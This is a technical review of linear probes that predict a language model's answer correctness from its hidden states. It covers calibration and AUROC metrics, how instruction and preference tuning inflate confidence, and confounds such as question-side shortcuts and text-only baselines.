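# Hidden-state correctness probes: confounds, failures to generalize, and what they show about retained calibration

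## What a correctness probe is and what it is asked to prove

A correctness probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer to a question is right. The language model's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. Engineers use such probes to flag answers that deserve a second look, and researchers also treat them as evidence about the model itself. Chat assistants have gone through extra training to follow instructions and please users, which usually leaves them overconfident. If a probe can still separate an assistant's right answers from its wrong ones, then perhaps the model has kept a sound estimate of its own reliability and merely fails to express it. Developers who believe this will look for a way to bring out the existing estimate, while those who doubt it will have to train the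 model to form one.

### Hidden states, layers and positions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of activations called the hidden state. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters typically has about 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A final matrix converts the last layer's hidden state into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, and the model draws its next token from them.

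A hidden state depends only on the text up to its own position, so a probe's position limits what it can detect. At the last token of the prompt, the state reflects only the question, so a probe there predicts whether the model will answer correctly. At the answer's tokens, or just after them, the state also reflects what the model wrote. *HARISSA* (2026), a system of self-checks for models that run on local devices, uses one probe before the answer and one after it, and the one after predicts correctness better.

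When a model reasons at length before answering, "before the answer" can mean before any reasoning or partway through it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reads the hidden states over the prompt and the first 16 to 128 generated tokens, and uses a detector to pick out responses that have already stated an answer in that stretch. Without such a filter, a probe meant to work before the answer may be reading an answer the model has already given.

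### Building the probe

The researcher collects questions with checkable answers, samples an answer to each from the model, and grades it: y = 1 if it is right, y = 0 if it is wrong. She then extracts the hidden state h at a chosen layer and position and fits

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The vector w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and p is the predicted probability that the answer is right. Fitting finds the w and b that minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], usually with a penalty on large weights. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe scores an answer by how far its hidden state lies along that direction. The last step is to test the probe on questions that were not used to fit it.

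A probe has to be tested on held-out questions because it can fit its training questions without detecting correctness. With 600 training examples in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear boundary will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. This risk of overfitting is also a reason to keep the probe simple. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted probes on 600 examples per domain and tested them on 400, across five open models. Logistic regression gave the best-calibrated predictions of correctness, and small neural networks increased calibration error in every domain. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found two-layer networks no better than linear probes, and got its best validation results from mean-pooled activations rather than from any single layer.

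Most studies pick a single layer, and they need data separate from the test set to pick it. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces a model's knowledge from its training data to its outputs, fits one logistic regression per layer on the last token's state, selects the layer that does best on a development set, and then evaluates it on the test set. Trying 32 layers on the test set and reporting the best result would overstate the probe's performance, because that result would be partly luck.

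For every question, *LUMOS* pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, drawn from the model's own generations where possible. "Correctness" here therefore describes an answer supplied to the model, whether or not the model was inclined to give it. If the correct answers come from an answer key, the probe could also learn to tell the key's wording from the model's. The reported figure is the average probe score on correct answers, so a probe that gave 0.9 to every answer would score very well without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

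The labels also vary. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses either a right-or-wrong grade for a single answer or the share of right answers over 50 samples of the same question. The share measures how often the model gets the question right, so a probe fitted to it isn't trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

### Calibration and discrimination

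Predicted probabilities can be good in two different ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so 70% of the answers that get a probability of 0.7 are right. Formally, P(correct | p = q) = q for every value q. Discrimination is how well the probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of their numerical values.

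The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s_right > s_wrong) + ½ P(s_right = s_wrong).

Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For calibration the usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the N predictions into M bins by their probability and averages the gap between accuracy and mean predicted probability, weighting each bin B_m by its size:

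ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

Suppose a model gives ten answers. Four of the first five are right, and two of the other five. Three scorers assign them probabilities:

| Scorer | First five (4 right) | Other five (2 right) | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

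For scorer A, each bin holds half the answers and misses by 0.10, so ECE is 0.10. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 12 of them and ties in 10. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. Scorer B ranks the answers as A does but is badly overconfident. Scorer C gives every answer the overall success rate, so its ECE is 0 even though it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a guesser who always reports 50% on a fair yes-or-no task. The Brier score, the mean of (p − y)², reflects both calibration and ranking.

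So neither number can replace the other, and *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to give their confidence before and after reasoning, warns that improving one alone can worsen the other. ECE figures from different papers are also hard to compare because the papers calculate it differently. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, use ten bins of equal width; Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use ten bins with equal numbers of answers; and Tian and colleagues average squared gaps.

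### What tuning does to a model's confidence

A base model is a model after pretraining only. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with good responses. Preference tuning then pushes it towards responses that people prefer, through either reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), often with an algorithm named PPO, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses. The result is an aligned model. Early studies disagreed about which stage harms calibration. Zhu and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B and attributed the harm to instruction tuning, finding that RLHF on top of it did no significant further harm. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to state their confidence from 0 to 10. PPO and DPO models gave mostly high scores, while the instruction-tuned models they were built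 from gave a wider range. They traced this to reward models, which gave a higher score to a response when it came with a high confidence score than when the identical response came with a low one. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Zhu's team measured token probabilities and Leng's measured stated confidence. Zhu's RLHF run also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and which, in the same paper, limited the harm from instruction tuning. Tian and colleagues found that RLHF worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's output probabilities, but that the confidence ChatGPT and GPT-4 stated was often better calibrated than their output probabilities.

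Work from 2026 finds that calibration suffers at every stage of tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their aligned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19 with the same plain prompt, and to 0.22 with the chat format that users see. The increase varied widely between models, with ECE going from 0.057 to 0.080 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.384 for Gemma 3 4B. The aligned models' stated confidence was also less well calibrated. They gave an answer 16 to 27 points more confidence, on average, when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied it, and GPT-5.2 showed the same bias. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed Tülu 3, an openly documented tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, through its successive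 checkpoints. It counted wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.95 on 22,267 factual questions. The base model made 63 such errors, rising to 258 after supervised instruction tuning, 621 after DPO, and 852 after a final round of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Some of the paper's other figures need care, because one table shows tuning lowering Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52.3% to 41.6%, while another shows accuracy rising on both question sets. Both tables show confident errors increasing more than tenfold, so that result is safer to rely on.

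The pattern has exceptions. Xie and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning promotes calibration because it fits the model's probabilities to the frequencies in its data, while PPO and DPO destroy calibration by maximizing reward. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B cut its ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. But their training data covered the tasks they tested, and their argument depends on this overlap, since probabilities match frequencies only where the training data resemble the test. General instruction data do not resemble a trivia quiz, and *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) gives that mismatch as a reason why supervised tuning can degrade calibration. Question format also matters. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that calibration degraded on many multiple-choice measures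 but may have improved on open-ended questions.

A model's confidence can be misleading before it reasons and useful afterward, so a result measured at one position may not hold at another. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained variants of one Qwen model on the same mathematics problems and scored confidence by how peaked the next-token distribution was. Before any reasoning, the reinforcement-learning variant had an average AUROC of 0.320, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to be more confident on the problems it went on to fail. After reasoning, its confidence was the most useful of any variant's. Keeping only the most confident tenth of its sampled solutions raised its majority-vote accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, while the same filter hurt the variants trained by supervised fine-tuning and by distillation from a larger model.

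### The retained-calibration claim

The retained-calibration claim holds that an aligned model keeps calibrated uncertainty in its hidden states even though its stated or output confidence is miscalibrated. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, start from a similar hypothesis, that a pretrained model already contains a weak confidence-related structure that its output fails to express. They trained a model to state a confidence p, with a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2qp − p², which is highest when the model reports p = q. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy barely changed. This result fits the hypothesis, but the training rewarded correctness thousands of times, so it could also have taught the model an estimate it did not have. Their comparison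 of internal representations before and after training shows little overall change, which favours the hypothesis without ruling out the alternative.

Huang and colleagues fitted probes to 2,000 right and 2,000 wrong answers, all of them confident. For the Mistral-7B base model, AUROC ran from 0.739 at layer 8 to 0.809 at layer 31; after ten epochs of DPO, it ran from 0.735 to 0.804. They conclude that truthfulness remains linearly separable and that the distortion is in the output. But AUROC measures discrimination, so the result leaves calibration untested. The source of the wrong answers also weakens the inference. By the paper's own counts, the base model made fewer than 200 confident errors on the whole question set, so most of the 2,000 wrong answers cannot have been its own. The probes on the base model's states were apparently predicting another checkpoint's mistakes, and they did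 so about as well as the probes on the tuned model's states.

A good AUROC is far from enough to establish the retained-calibration claim, which requires seven things to be true. Any one of them can fail while the others hold.

1. The probe reads more than the text. Topic, format and general difficulty, which any competent reader could infer from the question, already predict a good deal. A text-only baseline, a predictor that never sees the hidden states, measures how much. In *HARISSA* such a baseline reached an AUROC of 0.74 on a set of hard reasoning tasks but only 0.53 on medical exam questions. The choice of baseline matters as well. In *Operational Proto-Introspection*, among responses that had not yet stated an answer, hidden states scored 0.758 against 0.515 for surface features of the text, though only 45 of those responses were wrong. Across questions, a fine-tuned language model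 reading the visible text was a stronger opponent, and the hidden states did not beat it.

2. The signal belongs to this model. Hidden states may encode a richer sense of difficulty than a simple text classifier can extract, and still hold nothing specific to the model under study, such as whether it retrieved this particular fact. A peer probe tests for that: it uses another model's hidden states to predict the target model's correctness. If the peer does equally well, the probe has found hard questions rather than self-knowledge.

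3. The signal holds on new data. A direction that separates right from wrong answers in trivia may track whatever makes trivia hard, such as obscure names, and mean nothing in arithmetic. The test is transfer, which means applying the probe without refitting to data unlike its training data.

4. The probabilities stay calibrated. Logistic regression matches its average prediction to the share of right answers in its training set almost by construction, so a low ECE on similar questions owes something to the labels that went into the fit. Ranking can survive a change of data when calibration does not: on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) kept its ranking but lost its probability scale.

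5. The probe adds to the model's output probabilities. An aligned model can resemble scorer B in the table, with a sound ranking and inflated numbers. The information is then already in the output, and rescaling would recover it with no probe at all. The fair comparison therefore includes the logit margin, the difference between the model's output scores for two candidate answers such as YES and NO, as *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) does.

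6. The model represents the uncertainty and uses it. A probe shows that correctness is decodable, meaning that a trained classifier can recover it from the hidden states. The classifier may be assembling its prediction from traces, such as the rarity of a name, that play no part in how the model arrives at its confidence. Evidence of use takes an intervention: change the activations along the relevant direction and see whether behaviour follows. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* pairs its probes with edits of that kind, aimed at the model's stated confidence.

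7. The signal survived tuning. This needs the same model before and after, and even then a refitted probe can mislead, because it is free to find a new signal where an old one has gone. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked how well models recall information given earlier in the prompt. Between the base and instruction-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, probe accuracy jumped from 0.787 to 0.953, so "retained" would be the wrong word for what happened there. In a separate reinforcement-learning run of 2,400 steps, the model's recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510 while a refitted probe showed no trend. That looks like retention, but the paper itself cautions that failing to detect a trend does not prove the encoded information stayed constant.

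## Comparing the probe with predictors that see only the text

A probe can score well just by detecting the type of question, so its accuracy is evidence about the model only where it exceeds that of the strongest text-only baseline. These baselines range from a one-line rule based on topic to a fine-tuned language model.

### Shortcuts in question sets

Topic is the simplest shortcut. Suppose a test has 500 questions on a topic where the model gets 90% right, and 500 on a topic where it gets 20% right. A predictor that recognises the topic and nothing else gives every question in the first group 0.9 and every question in the second 0.2. The model has 450 + 100 = 550 right answers and 50 + 400 = 450 wrong ones, which make 247,500 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 450 × 400 = 180,000 of them, and the scores tie in the 62,500 pairs that come from a single topic. So

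AUROC = (180,000 + ½ · 62,500) / 247,500 = 0.85.

The predictor's ECE is 0, because 90% of the answers it scores 0.9 are right, as are 20% of those it scores 0.2. Yet every answer within a topic gets the same score, so AUROC there is 0.5 and the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. A probe with the same ECE and overall AUROC would seem to support the retained-calibration claim, although a list of topics and their success rates would produce the same figures. Reporting AUROC within each topic would reveal this.

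RAGTruth is a set of model responses to three kinds of task, in which human annotators marked hallucinations, meaning statements that the source material in the prompt does not support. LLaMA-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text responses, which turn structured data into prose, but in only 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.70 for SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states, and 0.73 or 0.75, depending on the version, for ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the model's internal mechanisms. Within each task, the AUROC of the 0.73 version was 0.40 on data-to-text, 0.64 on question answering and 0.58 on summaries.

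The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a standard format for structured data, and a logistic regression on LLaMA's last layer identified them perfectly. Any probe trained on the pooled data could therefore use the task as a shortcut. Some signal remained without this shortcut, since a plain logistic regression on hidden states scored 0.80 overall and 0.64 to 0.69 within the tasks. The within-task scores were only 0.56 to 0.60 when Dubanowska and colleagues used the settings that had worked best on the pooled data.

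Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe several other shortcuts in popular question sets. One is the question's format. In Mintaka, a general-knowledge set, LLaMA-3-8B got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right but 40% of the numerical ones. Another is incomplete answer keys. ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, includes one about what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in. Its key lists only "physics", so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, although he worked in that field too. A predictor then learns to expect failure whenever a question is about somebody's field, a pattern that correcting the key would remove. A third shortcut is time, because a model usually fails on questions about events after its training data ends and on questions such as Barack Obama's current age.

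In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests using only the number of tokens in the prompt, with an AUROC of 0.66.

On some datasets, a probe can learn only shortcuts. SelfAware, which its makers presented as a test of self-knowledge, asks models to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" Each question has the same label for every model, whatever the model knows. Seo and colleagues point out that reading comprehension is enough to label the questions correctly.

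### The Approximate Question-side Effect

Nobody can list every shortcut in a dataset, so Seo and colleagues estimate their combined effect. Their measure, the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), is the performance of a predictor built on a different and much smaller model:

1. Ask the target model each question x and record k = 1 if its answer is right and k = 0 if it is wrong.
2. Take the target model's hidden state s at the point where the answer begins, train a classifier φ to predict k from it, and measure its performance A(φ(s)) on held-out questions. A can be AUROC or accuracy.
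3. Feed the same questions to sBERT, a model with 22.7 million parameters that turns a text into a vector summarising its meaning. Call the vector s′.
4. Train a second classifier φ′, of the same design, to predict the target model's k from s′. Its performance is AQE = A(φ′(s′)).
5. Subtract to get the model-side remainder, A(φ(s)) − A(φ′(s′)).

The method assumes that sBERT's vector holds the same question-side information as the target's hidden state. It also assumes that sBERT knows too few facts for its own knowledge to help predict the target's. Finally, writing s_Q and s_M for the question-side and model-side parts of the hidden state, it assumes that their contributions add:

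A(φ(s_Q, s_M)) ≈ A(φ(s_Q)) + A(φ(s_M)).

The table gives AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. HotpotQA questions combine several facts, and Explain questions ask for a description of a named subject. To make the refined versions, Seo and colleagues either removed question types that are easy to guess or tested on topics absent from training.

| Question set | AQE | Hidden-state probe | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
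| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, no yes-or-no or numerical questions | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.116 |
| Mintaka, the same and new topics | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Explain, original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
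| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

Two of the remainders for the original sets differ from the published ones. The paper prints 0.085 for Mintaka because it subtracts 0.686 instead of Mintaka's own AQE, and 0.122 for HotpotQA because it gives that set's AQE as 0.701 in one place and 0.684 in another. AQE was 0.68 on two more sets, HaluEval and SimpleQuestions. So on every original set, a small model with no access to LLaMA predicted LLaMA's success with an AUROC of at least 0.67. ParaRel's 0.83 is close to the figure in the two-topic example, and the reason is similar. LLaMA's success rate is near 0 or 1 in many of ParaRel's topics.

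The assumption that the contributions add is wrong. It can't hold for raw AUROC, because two useless predictors score 0.5 each and would sum to 1, a perfect score. Subtracting AQE from the probe's score avoids this problem, but if the contributions added, removing the shortcuts would leave that difference unchanged. Instead, the difference doubled on ParaRel, rose by 0.07 on HotpotQA and fell by more than half on Explain.

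Seo and colleagues take the increases to mean that the probe makes more use of model-side information once the shortcuts are gone. There is a duller explanation. Suppose the question-side and model-side scores are independent, and each is normally distributed with the same spread among right and wrong answers. Let the two groups' means lie d_Q standard deviations apart on the question-side score and d_M apart on the model-side score. The best combination of the two scores then has

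d = √(d_Q² + d_M²) and AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Squared separations add, and AUROCs don't. Solving these equations with ParaRel's figures gives a model-side score whose own AUROC is 0.78 on the original set and 0.69 on the refined one. The model-side signal gets weaker while the remainder doubles, because on the original set the question had already used up most of the room below 1.

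The comparison isn't a clean test of additivity either, because regrouping the questions by topic also meant testing the probe on unfamiliar topics, which could itself have weakened the signal. But it does show that remainders can't be compared between datasets or read as the share of a probe's performance that comes from self-knowledge. A positive remainder shows only that the hidden state contains information missing from sBERT's vector, and that information may still be about the question.

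A better comparison is to train one classifier on the text features alone and another on the text features plus the probe's score, then check whether the second better predicts which held-out answers are correct. This requires no assumption about how the contributions of the text features and the probe combine, but the result still depends on how good the text features are.

### ConfabQA: separating dates from knowledge

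Many tests mix easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training cutoff. "Correct" and "before the cutoff" then become nearly the same label, and a predictor that sees only the text can guess it from a year in the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) introduces ConfabQA, a benchmark built to separate the two. Its 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema cover 143 well-known facts from before the cutoff, 153 obscure facts from before the cutoff, and 488 facts from after it. Most tests lack questions like the obscure ones, which the model tends to get wrong even though the training data probably contained the answers. Qwen3-1.7B got 62% of the well-known questions right, 33% of the obscure ones and 19% of those after the cutoff.

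Kazei compressed the hidden state at the last prompt token to 16 dimensions, fitted a logistic regression at each layer, and compared the best layer's accuracy with four baselines on the same splits of the data:

- the frequencies of words and word pairs in the question;
- eight numerical features, such as the question's length, the year it names and its count of capitalised words;
- the same eight features plus the domain;
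- all of these plus the category (well-known, obscure or post-cutoff), which amounts to a human estimate of difficulty.

| Questions | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Strongest baseline | Probe | Probe minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 points |
| Before the cutoff (296) | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 points |
| Obscure only (153) | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 points |

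On the questions from before the cutoff, the probe beats guessing by 32 points and the strongest baseline by 3. The probe's accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points between splits, so a 3-point margin is hard to distinguish from zero. Repeated tests on class-balanced subsamples supported a small margin on the full set, but not within the narrower groups. The comparison slightly favors the probe because its figure is the best of 29 layers, while the baseline's is the best of four. But the fourth baseline uses a human judgement that no reader of the question would have. Against the other three, the probe's margin on the full set is 4.5 points.

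The same procedure predicted upcoming refusals 7.4 points better than the strongest baseline, so the near-null result is not due to an insensitive method. Errors in the answer key are a greater concern. Kazei had not checked the answers systematically before the experiments, and an automated audit of 400 post-cutoff questions flagged 22 with wrong answers or false premises and 43 that were ambiguous. When a stricter grader with web access marked the responses again, the correctness probe's margin over word frequencies rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points. This 3.8-point increase is larger than the whole advantage in the table.

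On balanced samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, two larger sets of factual questions, Llama 3.2 3B's correctness probe beat the strongest baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B's. Model size doesn't explain the gap, since Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and its margin on PopQA was only 5.8 points. Refusals, which were labeled as failures, don't fully explain it. Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions, but excluding refusals still left margins of 20.8 and 17.7 points.

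Llama's signal also partly transferred to other datasets. Kazei fitted each model's probe on one of the three datasets and applied it unchanged to the other two. Llama's probe kept about 81% of its average margin over always guessing the more common outcome, while the probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B did worse than guessing on average. But guessing is a much weaker baseline than the text baselines, so the 81% does not show how much of what transferred was specific to Llama.

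Kazei's suggested cause is a stage in Llama 3's post-training that taught the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. The published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. If this is the cause, tuning strengthened the signal or even created it, which bears directly on the retained-calibration claim. The study can't confirm the cause, because it probed only instruction-tuned models and Llama differs from the others in other ways too.

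### What the answer gives away

Once the model has answered, a text-only baseline can also use the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, models read a set of premises and wrote the conclusion, and probes on their hidden states appeared to predict whether the conclusion was correct. The paper then fitted a baseline to ten surface features of the written answer, covering its length, format and completeness. Two AI judges, which agreed in at least 99% of cases, provided the correctness labels. On new data from the 4-billion-parameter model, the ten features reached an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states. Under a more lenient marking standard, the figures were 0.970 and 0.837. Adding the hidden states to the ten features did not improve the predictions. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and incomplete conclusions, which a reader can spot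 without following the logic.

The same experiment shows how labels can create a signal. An earlier version graded answers by keyword overlap, which depends partly on how long and complete an answer looks, so any measure of those properties will help predict the grade. With these labels the probe scored 0.856 and the surface features 0.870, again on new data. When the judges replaced the keyword rule, the share of answers graded strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, so at least 65% of the answers that had passed the keyword check were wrong. Testing on new problems did not reveal this error because the keyword rule had graded those problems too.

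Moving the probe to a position before the answer did not help. At that position, four features of the problem, including the number of premises and the prompt's length, beat every hidden-state probe on new data. The paper concludes only that free-form generation can't show whether the hidden states carry information about correctness, so its main experiment restricts every answer to YES or NO.

Reasoning models write long traces before they answer, which gives a predictor that sees only the text even more to use. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. They decided in advance that a probe would count as using the hidden states only if it beat the best text baseline by 0.05 in AUROC. Their correctness probe scored 0.81 at both sizes.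 A baseline built from eleven features of the trace, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, scored 0.78 and 0.77, so the probe fell short of the margin.

That verdict depended on the learning method used for the baseline. The 0.78 and 0.77 came from gradient-boosted decision trees, which can capture nonlinear relationships and interactions between features. A logistic regression on the same eleven features scored 0.75 and 0.74, and the probe would have beaten it by the required margin at both sizes. A study that uses a flexible classifier for the probe and a simple one for the text features can therefore make the probe appear to succeed. Adding the probe's score to the eleven features did raise AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the probe contributed some information that the features lacked.

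The probes did worse at finding where a trace goes wrong. Subhnil and colleagues sampled new continuations from successive points in each failed trace and looked for the step after which the success rate never again rose above 10%. Because this step tends to come late, a rule that always picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through the trace is a strong baseline. At 4 billion parameters, the rule came within two steps of the target in 46.9% of traces. A probe trained to find that step averaged 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. At 8 billion parameters, where they tested a different probe, the rule scored 50.3% and the probe 42.9%. The hidden states may contain some information about the failing step, since averaging five of the smaller model's probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training settings. The target is noisy, because each success rate came from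 at most 16 continuations.

### Evidence of a signal beyond the text

In *FACTCHECKMATE*, an early defence of probing, Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) predicted wrong answers from the hidden states over the question alone, usually with more than 70% accuracy on balanced data. To check whether their classifier was only sorting questions, they retrained it on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. For Llama-2-7B on medical exam questions, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 52.3%, close to chance. They concluded that question difficulty played no part.

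The control is too weak for that conclusion. Fixed word vectors carry no context, and pooling them into one vector loses most of what a reader would take from the sentence. So the result shows only that one crude representation of the text fails, for one model on one dataset. Medical exam questions may also offer unusually few shortcuts, since the text-only baseline in the HARISSA study was near chance on them too. Shortcuts look more likely on MMLU, where the classifier for Llama-2-7B was 91.7% accurate even without the last three tokens of the question. Alnuhait and colleagues had turned MMLU's multiple-choice items into open questions and required an exact match with the correct option, so the model's answer may have been almost certain to be marked wrong when that option was a long phrase. They did not run the word-embedding control on MMLU.

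Di Cicco's programming study gives stronger evidence. It used 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, and a probe on the hidden state of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at the last prompt token, before the model had written any code. The probe predicted whether the first attempt would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. Three more flexible models of prompt length did no better, so the baseline's simplicity doesn't explain the gap here.

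Beating the baseline still leaves open how much of the 0.881 comes from prompt length. To find out, Di Cicco used residualization, which subtracts from each activation whatever a chosen variable can predict. For activation j and prompt length ℓ, a linear regression on the training data fits

h_j = a_j + b_j·ℓ + r_j,

where a_j and b_j are constants and r_j is the residual, the part that length does not predict. The same a_j and b_j then give the residuals for the test data, so that no test information leaks into the fit. After repeating this for all 2,560 activations, Di Cicco trained a new probe on the residuals. Its AUROC was 0.842, so most of the signal survived.

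This kind of residualization removes only linear effects. Suppose the rescaled prompt length ℓ is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and some activation equals ℓ². The best-fitting line is flat, so subtracting it removes only a constant. The activation still separates medium prompts from short and long ones, and a new probe can use it, so the residual AUROC can be too high. The method can also remove too much. If the model is less likely to have learned the right algorithm for longer problems, and its hidden state encodes this, removing the effect of length also removes some of that information, which can make the residual AUROC too low.

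The effects of unmeasured variables also remain. Subhnil and colleagues subtracted the combined effect of five variables (trace length, difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number) from the probe's final score instead of from each activation. AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.73 for the smaller model and to 0.72 for the larger. The drop was bigger than Di Cicco found, though the tasks and the position of the probe also differed.

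Comparing answers only within narrow bands of a variable avoids the linearity assumption, as long as each band contains enough right and wrong answers. LiveCodeBench sorts its tasks into easy, medium and hard. Di Cicco's probe may have been detecting these difficulty tiers, and neither the prompt-length baseline nor the residualization rules this out.

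## Separating question difficulty from the model's own knowledge

A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for others too, so a probe can predict correctness without detecting anything specific to the model under study. Suppose a question has difficulty δ, a model has ability a, and the model answers correctly with probability

P(correct) = sigmoid(a − δ).

This is the simplest formula of item response theory (IRT), which test designers use to place exam questions and students on a common scale. Suppose also that the model's hidden state encodes δ along some direction and contains nothing else useful. A probe fitted to the model's answers will find that direction, and its constant b will converge to a. Its probabilities will be perfectly calibrated, and if equal numbers of questions have success rates of 88%, 50% and 12%, its AUROC will be 0.84. Yet the probe's only information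 specific to this model is the number a, which came from the labels. A probe could make the same predictions from the hidden states of any other model that encodes δ.

Topic and format are only crude signs of δ, so beating a simple text-only baseline doesn't rule this out.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a condition they call privileged access, which requires a label to be hard to predict from the input and easy to predict from the hidden states. Taken literally, no hidden state at the end of a prompt can meet this condition, because the prompt and the fixed weights fully determine the state, so it can't contain information about the label that the prompt lacks. The condition makes sense only relative to a reader who doesn't have the weights. Song and colleagues, whose criterion Singh's team builds on, ask whether a model is more reliable about itself than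 any third party that uses no more computation. The model's own knowledge is then whatever such a third party can't work out from the question and the model's past results. Another language model of similar size is a natural stand-in for the third party.

### How much difficulty the hidden states hold

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models to predict a question's difficulty score rather than whether the model would answer it correctly. The scores came from human results for competition mathematics (AMC) and programming contests (Codeforces), and from language models' results on a public leaderboard for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The best probes reached Spearman correlations of 0.88 on AMC, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K, where 1 would mean that the predicted and actual difficulty rankings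 were identical. These figures are slightly inflated because each comes from the best of many layers and token positions.

Model size made little difference on AMC. A coding model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 0.84, while the best model, with 70 billion, reached 0.88. A model therefore seems to need much less capability to encode the difficulty of a competition problem than to solve it.

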